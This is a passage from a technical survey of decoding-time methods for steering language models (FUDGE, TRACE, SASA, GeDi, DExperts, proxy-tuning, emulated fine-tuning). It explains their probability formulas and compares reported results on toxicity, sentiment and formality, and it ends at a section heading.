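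$$P(x)\,\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = P(x \mid a)$$

With the true $F$, sampling one token at a time gives exactly the base model's distribution over texts with the attribute. If the attribute is a yes-or-no property, any two texts that have it keep their relative probabilities. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same ratio by finding the distribution closest to the base model's among those that never produce a text without the attribute.

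Exact sampling would therefore change only what the attribute requires in the text. But $F$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation, and *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes this sum as intractable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations.

### Training a classifier to predict the future

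An ordinary toxicity classifier is unsuitable for estimating $F$ because it scores only the text so far, so it would miss the risk in an opening that ends with "full of". *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proves a related result for a method that samples several texts in parallel. Averaging the final score over all continuations gives a lower mean squared error than any other estimate that uses only the text so far. The paper also calculates the error added by scoring the prefix alone.

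FUDGE trains its classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. A formal sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 training examples, one for each prefix, all labelled "formal". Many short prefixes, such as "I", appear with both labels. A classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss learns, for each prefix, the fraction of texts starting with it that are formal, which is $F$ for the training texts.

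In one generated couplet, for example, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE produced "pretty clear" rather than "clear", which would have rhymed two syllables too early.

### What makes the samples inexact

The proof needs the true $F$ for every prefix, and a trained classifier only estimates it. An error that multiplies the values of all candidate tokens by the same factor does no harm, because rescaling removes it. Errors that differ between candidates do change the distribution. Meng and colleagues bound the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the truth, the divergence between the exact distribution over texts of length $L$ and the actual one is less than

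$$(2L+2)\ln\delta$$

The bound shrinks to $2\ln\delta$ if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's value equals the average value after one more token, as 0.46 did in the toy case. For 20 tokens and errors of up to 10%, consistency lowers the bound from about 4.0 to about 0.19. Meng and colleagues therefore penalize inconsistent estimates when they train their own classifier, NADO.

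Another source of error is training text that the base model did not write. $F$ describes how this model tends to continue a prefix, and people may continue it differently. Yang and Klein avoided most of this problem in two of their three experiments by training on 10 million samples from GPT-2. In the third, on translation, they used sentences written by people. Meng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with NADO, which they trained on the translation model's own output. BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.96 for FUDGE to between 20.77 and 21.04, and formality rose slightly. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the matched training text. But NADO also received the Spanish sentence as input, while FUDGE's classifier received only the English, which may explain part of the improvement.

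Training on the base model's own output is difficult when few of the samples have the attribute. Meng and colleagues instead sample from a partly steered model and correct the samples' weights to account for the steering. In one test, the model had to write a sentence containing given keywords, which only the steering component received. The unsteered model included 8.5% of the keywords, and the steered model included 96.1%.

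To save time, FUDGE evaluates only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. Any other token gets zero probability, even if it would guarantee the attribute. In the topic experiment, the success score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the limit of 200 seems to lower the score only slightly.

Users who want stronger control can raise the classifier's value to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, the toy probabilities become 0.07, 0.37 and 0.56. The products then no longer add up to the squared value for the prefix, so the cancellation in the proof fails. Yang and Klein therefore left the exponent out of their couplet and translation experiments.

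### Combining attributes

Suppose that a text must have two attributes, $a$ and $b$. If they are conditionally independent given the text so far, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(a, b \mid cw) = P(a \mid cw)\,P(b \mid cw)$$

The program can then add the log-probabilities from one classifier per attribute to the base model's logits, with no further training. For the couplets, Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

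The assumption fails when one attribute makes the other less likely. Suppose the text should be political and non-toxic. After token A, half of all continuations are political and toxic, and the other half are non-political and non-toxic. Each desired attribute has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, although no continuation has both. After token B, 20% of continuations are political, 90% are non-toxic, and the two attributes are independent, so the product of 0.18 is correct. Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities therefore wrongly favors A over B.

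Weng and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the attributes are independent given the finished text. This can hold even in the example above, because the finished text determines whether it is political and whether it is toxic. They multiply the two classifiers' scores for each finished text and then average over continuations, which gives token A the correct value of 0. Their introduction instead describes multiplying the two averages, which would reintroduce the error. In their test on 7,500 openings, steering GPT-2 Large for both attributes made its text about as political as steering for politics alone and about as non-toxic as steering against toxicity alone. The two attributes conflicted little in that dataset, so the test was easier than the example.

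### FUDGE on couplets, topics and translation

For the couplet experiment, Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. A program checked all three requirements, and separate models measured grammaticality and perplexity.

| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
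|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as fine-tuning, and its text was equally grammatical but had higher perplexity. Even exact sampling would probably have raised perplexity, because GPT-2 wrote no valid couplets and so had to be steered towards text it rarely produces. Shakespeare's own results show the measures' limits, because the checker rejected some of his lines for old pronunciations and loose rhymes, and the perplexity model was built for modern English.

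PPLM failed because its classifiers, which take GPT-2's final hidden state as input, were very poor at detecting metre and rhyme. Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from the hidden state. FUDGE's classifiers instead take the text itself as input.

The topic experiment repeated the PPLM set-up, with seven topics, 20 openings and three samples for each pair of topic and opening. Each topic came with a list of words. The success score was the average number of different related words in the output that were not on the list, so a method could not score well by repeating the list.

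| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 |
| Adding a fixed amount to topic words' logits | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |

Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's text on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly more fluent. This weakens the earlier conclusion that editing internal vectors is better than reweighting the output. Adding a fixed amount to the logits of topic words did badly and often produced text that repeated those words, but FUDGE, which reweights tokens by a forecast, beat PPLM. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the 420 samples, while PPLM took a few hours.

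FUDGE's topic score is a rough approximation. Its classifier estimates the probability that a given word from a topic's word list will appear later. Requiring every word on the list would be too strict, so Yang and Klein multiply the sum of the log-probabilities by $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of words on the list and $\lambda$ is roughly how many of them should appear. They treat the words as independent, though words on one topic tend to appear together. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 increased success from 0.59 to 0.76, but it also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5 and lowered grammaticality from 0.79 to 0.74.

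The translation experiment turned informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. FUDGE's classifier learned formality from sentences about entertainment and music, and the evaluator that scored formality learned it from sentences about family and relationships. FUDGE raised formality from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. Translating first and then rewriting with a separate style model raised formality to 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewriting changed the meaning. After Yang and Klein fine-tuned the translation model on similar conversations, FUDGE raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48 and left BLEU almost unchanged.

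These gains are modest, and many of the edits only corrected punctuation or capitalization. All systems in this experiment always chose the most probable token, so the proof about exact sampling does not apply here.

### Calculating the future with a hidden Markov model

FUDGE needs a new classifier for each attribute, and each classifier must learn both what counts as the attribute and how the base model tends to continue a text. GeDi, from the same period, estimates the attribute's probability with a small language model trained on labelled text. TRACE (Weng et al.) separates the two tasks, using a simplified copy of the language model to predict continuations and a very simple classifier to score them.

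The copy is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of latent states, which determines the probabilities of the next token and the next latent state. The classifier gives each token $w$ a score $s(w)$ between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its token scores. Because both parts are so simple, the average score over all continuations no longer requires listing them. Let $B_t(j)$ be the average score of the tokens after position $t$ when the latent state is $j$. Starting from the end of the text, where $B_n(j) = 1$, the program works backwards:

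$$B_t(j) = \sum_{j'} P(j' \mid j)\left(\sum_{w} P(w \mid j')\,s(w)\right)B_{t+1}(j')$$

It does this once and reuses the values for every text. During generation, it only updates the probability of each latent state given the tokens so far and averages $B_t(j)$ over the states.

Suppose there are two latent states, calm and heated, that the state never changes, and that ten tokens remain. Tokens have an average score of 1 in the calm state and 0.8 in the heated state, so the average score of the remaining text is 1 if the state is calm and $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, if it is heated. Suppose also that tokens A, B and C each have a score of 1 and lead to the heated state with probabilities of 90%, 45% and 11%. The estimates of $F$ are then about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, which are the classifier values from the toy case.

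Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They report average maximum toxicity, the highest Perspective API score among 25 continuations of an opening, averaged over all openings. They compared TRACE with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts.

| Model | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
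|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | none | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| GPT-2 Large | DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 |
| Gemma-2B | none | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 |
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.39 |
| Gemma-2B | TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.68 |

TRACE matched DPO on GPT-2 Large and beat it on the newer Gemma-2B. TRACE's text was also more varied, so DPO's lower perplexity may partly reflect repetition. Generation took about 10% longer than with the base model, and training the classifier for a new attribute took ten seconds or less. The hidden Markov model has to be trained once for each language model, and its quality affects the results. On Gemma-2B, cutting its training data from 10 million samples to 1 million raised average maximum toxicity slightly, from 0.189 to 0.195.

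Weng and colleagues also report lower toxicity than FUDGE and PPLM, but they took most of the older results from earlier papers. In their table, PPLM makes GPT-2 more toxic, with a score of 0.520 against 0.385 for the unsteered model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, give PPLM the same perplexity, 32.58, but a toxicity of 0.376. Both tables probably describe the same text scored at different times, since Ko and colleagues warn that Perspective API changes. The comparison with DPO is more reliable because Weng and colleagues ran it themselves.

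TRACE's calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but that model is much cruder than the language model it copies. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) tries to improve the forecast by choosing the latent-state probabilities from the language model's embedding of the text so far. TRACE's classifier is also crude, because it gives a word the same score in every context. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted toxicity more accurately, but they suggest that a good forecast of the continuation can make up for a weaker classifier.

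Hidden Markov models can also enforce formal rules that a finished text either satisfies or violates. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to rules with nested structure, such as matching brackets.

### Classifiers that read the model's own hidden state

A separate classifier takes time to run, especially if it has to score every candidate token. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes a later design in which a small layer reads the base model's last hidden state and scores the whole vocabulary at once. Ko and colleagues' method, SASA, also uses the base model's hidden states, but it runs the model on each likely candidate and scores the resulting state.

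The classifier needs no gradient training. Ko and colleagues collected the model's hidden states for about 1.4 million non-toxic and 600,000 toxic comments. They calculated the two averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within the groups. With $v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)/2$ and $b$ halfway between the averages, the margin of a candidate token is

$$d(w) = \frac{v^{\top}(h_{cw}-b)}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

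where $h_{cw}$ is the hidden state after adding the token. A positive margin means that the text is on the non-toxic side. This linear score points in the same direction as the one in the LEACE formula, but SASA uses it to choose tokens instead of removing it. A softmax over the candidates turns the margins into weights $\pi(w)$, and the new distribution is

$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\,\exp(\beta\,\pi(w))$$

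Ko and colleagues present this as the best compromise between a high average weight and staying close to the base model, with $\beta$ setting the balance. It is the best choice for a single token but lacks the guarantee that Bayes' rule gives for a whole text. The classifier was trained on finished comments, so it estimates how toxic the text is now, whereas FUDGE and TRACE estimate how toxic it will be when finished. The hidden state may contain some information about what comes next, but the classifier isn't trained to use it.

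SASA still reduced toxicity considerably. On openings chosen because they reliably lead to toxic text, it lowered Llama-2-7B's average maximum toxicity from 0.870 to 0.426, while perplexity rose from 5.28 to 7.20. On the same kind of openings, it lowered average maximum toxicity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model already trained to follow instructions, from 0.727 to 0.234. The model's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 89% to 17%. Ko and colleagues do not report perplexity for that test, so the effect on fluency is unknown. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the newest and largest model in the SASA and TRACE experiments, but it is far smaller than today's leading models.

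SASA's closest competitor was reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which scores candidates with a separately trained model. SASA reached lower toxicity at the strongest setting, but RAD's toxicity was often lower at similar perplexity. With GPT-2 Large and non-toxic openings, RAD's toxicity was 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.05, and SASA's was 0.191 at 10.16. With Llama-2-7B and the difficult openings, RAD's was 0.550 at 6.86 and SASA's was 0.624 at 6.75. SASA had lower toxicity only at the highest perplexities, with 0.426 at 7.20 compared with 0.481 at 7.33 for RAD.

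SASA's clearer advantage over RAD was speed. Generating the Llama-2-7B test set took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD, although RAD ran without the caching that its designers recommend. SASA used slightly more memory, 17.3 gigabytes compared with 16.7 for RAD.

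## Contrasting an expert model with an anti-expert

FUDGE and TRACE use a classifier to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the wanted attribute if a given token comes next. Two ordinary language models can provide the same information if one is trained on text with the wanted attribute and the other on text with the unwanted one. When they give a token different probabilities, the difference is evidence about which attribute the finished text will have.

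### A class probability from two predictions

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got both predictions from a single model. They put a control code such as "positive" or "negative" at the start of every training text, so the model learned to predict the next token from the code as well as from the text. During generation it runs twice, once with each code. Write $P^{+}(w \mid c)$ for its prediction with the wanted code and $P^{-}(w \mid c)$ for its prediction with the unwanted code. The steering depends on their ratio:

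$$r(w) = \frac{P^{+}(w \mid c)}{P^{-}(w \mid c)}$$

The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the other class. By Bayes' rule, adding the token $w$ multiplies the odds of the wanted class by $r(w)$. If the odds are $O$ before the token, they are $O\,r(w)$ after it, which corresponds to a probability of

$$g(w) = \frac{O\,r(w)}{1 + O\,r(w)}$$

$O$ depends on the text so far. It is the prior odds multiplied by the ratios of all the earlier tokens. GeDi then reweights the base model's distribution:

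$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\,g(w)^{\omega}$$

As in FUDGE, an exponent above 1 strengthens the steering. In practice, Krause and colleagues also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text and remove some tokens with a low class probability.

Each label describes a whole training text, so $g(w)$ is a forecast about the whole text, like FUDGE's classifier value. The method is fast because two passes of the class-conditioned model score the entire vocabulary. With a 345-million-parameter guide, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without steering and 3.116 with PPLM.

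Taking a ratio also cancels whatever the two predictions have in common. A model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" too likely with either code, but if the word is equally likely with both, the ratio is 1 and the word gets no boost. Krause and colleagues tested this by steering GPT-2 XL towards a positive tone on 50 book openings. When the review model wrote the continuations itself, raters thought 61% of them resembled film reviews. When it only steered GPT-2 XL, they thought 2% did, and they rated the continuations 3.65 on average for positivity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the unsteered model.

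In a separate test with 100 samples per model, steering lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale. Raters scored the steered model's language higher than GPT-2 XL's, at 3.44 against 3.23 out of 4.

### DExperts and the odds

In DExperts, Liu and colleagues use the ratio directly instead of turning it into a class probability. They fine-tune two separate models, an expert on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert on text with the unwanted one. At each step, all three models read the same text, and the program adds the difference between the experts' logits to the base model's:

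$$z'(w) = z(w) + \alpha\left(z^{+}(w) - z^{-}(w)\right)$$

In terms of probabilities, this is

$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\,r(w)^{\alpha}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how much the contrast changes the base model's prediction. At $\alpha = 1$, the multiplier equals the factor by which the token shifts the odds of the attribute.

The contrast can lower the probability of harmless words that lead to harmful text. In one example, a woman rejects a man's advance and the text continues with "he grabbed". The toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his", so the contrast makes "her" less likely.

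A toy case shows how the ratio and the class probability differ. Suppose the expert gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last row of the table assumes even odds before the token ($O = 1$) and $\omega = 1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ratio $r(w)$ | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Class probability $g(w)$ | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
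| Contrast, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Contrast, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Class-probability steering | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Contrast can overshoot because the ratio has no upper limit, whereas a class probability cannot exceed 1. If the base model were an equal mixture of the expert and the anti-expert, it would give the tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The correct distribution for text with the attribute would then be the expert's own (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3), and multiplying by the class probability gives exactly that. Contrast at $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.17, 0.36 and 0.46, which makes A rarer than it is in text with the attribute.

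The size of the overshoot depends on the odds $O$ before the token. When $O$ is very small, the denominator of $g(w)$ is close to 1, so $g(w)$ is nearly proportional to $r(w)$ and the two methods agree. With odds of 1 to 9, class-probability steering would give the toy tokens probabilities of 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43, close to the result of contrast. With odds of 9 to 1, it would give 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, hardly different from the base model. Contrast at $\alpha = 1$ therefore steers every text as if the wanted attribute were very unlikely, even when it is already likely.

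GeDi's limit of 1 protects less than it seems to, because the recommended exponent was 30. If we ignore the adjustment for length, this exponent would give token C more than 99.9% of the probability in the toy case. The limit still matters among tokens that are almost certainly acceptable. Class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by a factor of only 1.3 when raised to the power 30, whereas contrast at $\alpha = 2$ separates the same two tokens by a factor of about 100.

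The lack of a limit is most dangerous for rare tokens, whose probabilities are least reliable. Suppose a nonsense token has a base probability of 0.00001, an expert probability of 0.0001 and an anti-expert probability of 0.0000001. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so at $\alpha = 2$ the multiplier is a million. The token would take about 80% of the probability from A, B and C. DExperts avoids this by truncating before it steers.

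### Detoxifying GPT-2

Liu and colleagues trained the expert on 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the anti-expert on 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had called toxic. They steered GPT-2 Large with $\alpha = 2$, generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. They measured diversity as the number of different three-word sequences, adjusted for length.

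| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

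DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters. Further pretraining, which changes the model's weights, gave about the same perplexity but was nearly three times as likely as DExperts to produce a toxic continuation. The non-toxic expert was hardly less toxic than GPT-2 when it generated text alone, so the improvement comes from contrasting it with the anti-expert rather than from the expert alone. Experts of 124 million parameters were enough to steer a base model of 774 million, although larger experts kept the text more fluent.

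The comparison with GeDi is less clear. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly works better than estimating a class probability, but the two systems also differed in other ways. GeDi used the guide that Krause and colleagues had released and the settings they recommended, including a penalty on repeated words, which may have raised its perplexity. Those settings were developed for always choosing the most probable token, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled tokens.

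Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 openings and judged DExperts less toxic than each competitor more often than the reverse. The margin over GPT-2 itself was only 10%, with equal fluency. This small margin is consistent with the automatic scores. If all openings were equally likely to lead to toxic text, a 52% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would mean a chance of about 3% per text, so most pairs would contain no toxic text.

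DExperts also works with little data. After training on about 650 comments, which took around three minutes on one graphics processor, the experts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Training on more data reduced toxicity further. Someone with an unusual definition of harmful text could therefore build an anti-expert from a few hundred examples.

### Steering sentiment in both directions

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on a similar number of negative ones. The same pair can steer toward either sentiment, because a negative $\alpha$ swaps the expert and the anti-expert. Anyone with a detoxifying pair can therefore use it to make text more toxic, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

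The openings came from web text and were sorted by the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations. Neutral openings led to positive and negative continuations about equally often, while for negative openings all 25 continuations were negative. The next table gives the share of positive continuations when steering towards positive text.

| Method | Neutral openings | Negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
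| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| Further pretraining on positive text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| Positive expert on its own | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |

The positive expert did best on negative openings, but it tended to make every text about films, and its perplexity was more than twice GPT-2's. DExperts kept most of the control over sentiment at a lower perplexity, which agrees with Krause and colleagues' result on book openings. Steering towards negative text was easier. On openings that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, DExperts reduced the share of positive continuations from 99% to 36%.

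These scores may overstate how well DExperts controls sentiment, because the classifier that measured sentiment was trained on the same film reviews as the experts. The human ratings are therefore important. When the task was to continue a positive opening with negative text, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and further pretraining in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi controlled sentiment almost as well, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the opening.

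Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3.2$ because raising $\alpha$ further reduced fluency more and strengthened the sentiment less. Strong steering can also change a sentence's meaning. In a preliminary test on rewriting sentences, a review that praised the food but complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant".

### Why an anti-expert alone does worse

People may have examples of what they want to avoid but none of what they want. DExperts can then use the base model as its own expert, which changes the formula to

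$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\left(\frac{P(w \mid c)}{P^{-}(w \mid c)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This contrast is weaker because the base model also makes unwanted tokens likely. In the toy case at $\alpha = 2$, token A keeps a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.05 with a real expert. The problem is worst when the opening makes the base model likely to produce the unwanted attribute. After a negative opening, GPT-2 and the negative model both give high probability to negative words, so the ratio of their probabilities does little to identify positive ones. This explains why the anti-expert alone produced positive text only 4.4% of the time.

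The ratio also no longer cancels the effect of the anti-expert's domain. GPT-2 learned from web pages and the toxic model from online comments, so the contrast penalises words that are typical of comments even if they are not toxic. The base probability is now raised to the power $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ it is cubed, which concentrates probability on the tokens GPT-2 already favours and may account for much of the drop in diversity from 0.84 to 0.73.

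Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, found the same weakness with a different rule, which only lowers the probability of tokens that the anti-expert makes more likely. They trained their anti-expert on the most toxic 5% of a web corpus, so its training text was similar to GPT-2's. On 1,225 difficult openings, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%. When they applied it to a model further trained on the least toxic 5%, the share fell from 11.2% to 6.1%. An anti-expert trained on the most toxic 2% lowered this to 5.75%. The anti-expert thus reduced the toxic share by about a quarter on its own and by nearly half when combined with non-toxic training, but most of the total reduction came from the non-toxic training.

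### Proxy-tuning: contrasting a model before and after training

The difference between an expert and an anti-expert can capture the effects of any fine-tuning, not only an attribute such as toxicity. The expert is then a small fine-tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds the difference between their logits to the logits of a much larger model, with $\alpha = 1$, and calls this method proxy-tuning.

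In their main experiment, the researchers used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2, one with chat training and one without, as the small pair. They used this pair to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter version and compared the result with Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model.

| Test | Small chat model | Large base model | Proxy-tuned large model | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
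| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes an average of 88.1% of the gap between the large base model and the large chat model. The method closed only about 53% of the gap on arithmetic, but it did better than the chat model on written answers to misleading questions. The base model scores extremely low because it has not learned to follow instructions, and by the same calculation the small chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap. The large model's knowledge helps, but it accounts for much less of the improvement than a reader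 might infer from the 88.1% average.

For programming, adding the large model often did not help. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 53.6% of the problems in a Python benchmark on its own, while the 70-billion-parameter base model steered by it solved 50.6%. Proxy-tuning can be seen as adding the difference between the large and small base models to the small tuned model. The researchers suggest that this difference consists of general knowledge, which adds little to a model already specialised in code.

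Fine-tuning the small model on one task gave better results. After training on arithmetic problems, the small model scored 40.6% alone. Steering the 70-billion-parameter model with it gave 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for training the large model directly. More than 99.7% of the steered answers put four hash signs before the final number, an unusual format that only the small tuned model had been trained on. The lack of an upper limit on the ratio helps here because it lets the contrast promote a token that the base model would almost never choose. Truncating the base model's next-token distribution first, as DExperts does, could have removed that token.

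On misleading questions, raising the steering strength $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2 made the answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that strong steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had arrived at the same formula from reinforcement learning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward while staying close to the original, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The best model gives a text $x$ the probability

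$$P_{\text{tuned}}(x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$\frac{R(x)}{\beta} = \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{P_{\text{base}}(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The log-ratio of the probabilities that a tuned model and its untuned version assign to a whole text is therefore an implicit reward for that text. Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from a pair of models of one size and applies it to a base model of another size.

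Sampling exactly from the resulting distribution would require a sum over all possible texts, which is also the obstacle in FUDGE. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale the probabilities at every token. This is an approximation unless all the models are the same size, in which case it is exact because the base model and the anti-expert cancel, leaving the tuned model.

The researchers tested three model families on 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Steering a large base model with a small pair of tuned and untuned models produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. Steering a small base model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly teaches a model to give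 satisfying answers. However, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error only 61% of the time. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

The implicit rewards can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their log-ratios in a weighted sum during generation. Changing this weighting moved the output smoothly between the two goals without further training.

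They also tested whether large ratios for rare tokens harmed the text by switching off the adjustment from the large base model for tokens outside the small tuned model's most probable set. When that set covered 95% of the probability, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but when it covered 90%, they rose to 0.352. Helpfulness hardly changed. Large ratios could cause harm in principle, but there was little sign of it in these models.

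For most tokens, the small tuned model and the steered large model made similar predictions. The small model could therefore draft several tokens at a time for the larger one to check, which made generation about 2.5 times faster without changing the output.

### Newer models and variants

All these versions add logits token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit all the models share. It steers Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B, a small model from a different family. The steered Llama model consistently outperformed both the unsteered one and the tuned OLMo2-1B.

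The expert and anti-expert can also differ in their training data. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the contrast between two such small models to make a large model behave as if it had learned from only one of the two datasets. The paper notes that adding logits can reproduce the intended model exactly only if the true difference is linear in the logits. As an alternative, it bans the $k$ tokens on which the small models diverge most in the unwanted direction, which avoids multiplying probabilities by an unbounded ratio.

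*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses a logit difference both when training the small model and when generating text. It warns that giving this difference too much weight can pass the large model's errors on to the small one.

In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast layers within the base model instead of using additional models. Predictions can be read from a model's intermediate layers as well as its last one. Their method strengthens the predictions of a layer associated with safe text and weakens those of layers associated with toxic text and false statements. They report less toxicity and better fluency than earlier methods on several open models. However, the method needs access to the model's layers, whereas Liu and colleagues used DExperts to reduce GPT-3's toxicity through an API.

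*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) closely follows DExperts' experimental design on three newer models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B, but uses 3 continuations per opening instead of 25 and a sampling temperature of 0.1. Saglam and Kalogerias also rerun all the competing methods instead of reusing the published scores, because Perspective API has changed since 2021.

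## Letting a model diagnose and correct its own text

An anti-expert has to be trained on unwanted text, but a large language model's training data already contains plenty of it. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) therefore use the base model as its own anti-expert by giving it a short description of what to avoid. They test self-diagnosis, in which they ask the model whether a finished text has a given attribute, and self-debiasing, in which they change the next-token distribution during generation. Self-debiasing never uses the model's answer from self-diagnosis.

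### Self-diagnosis

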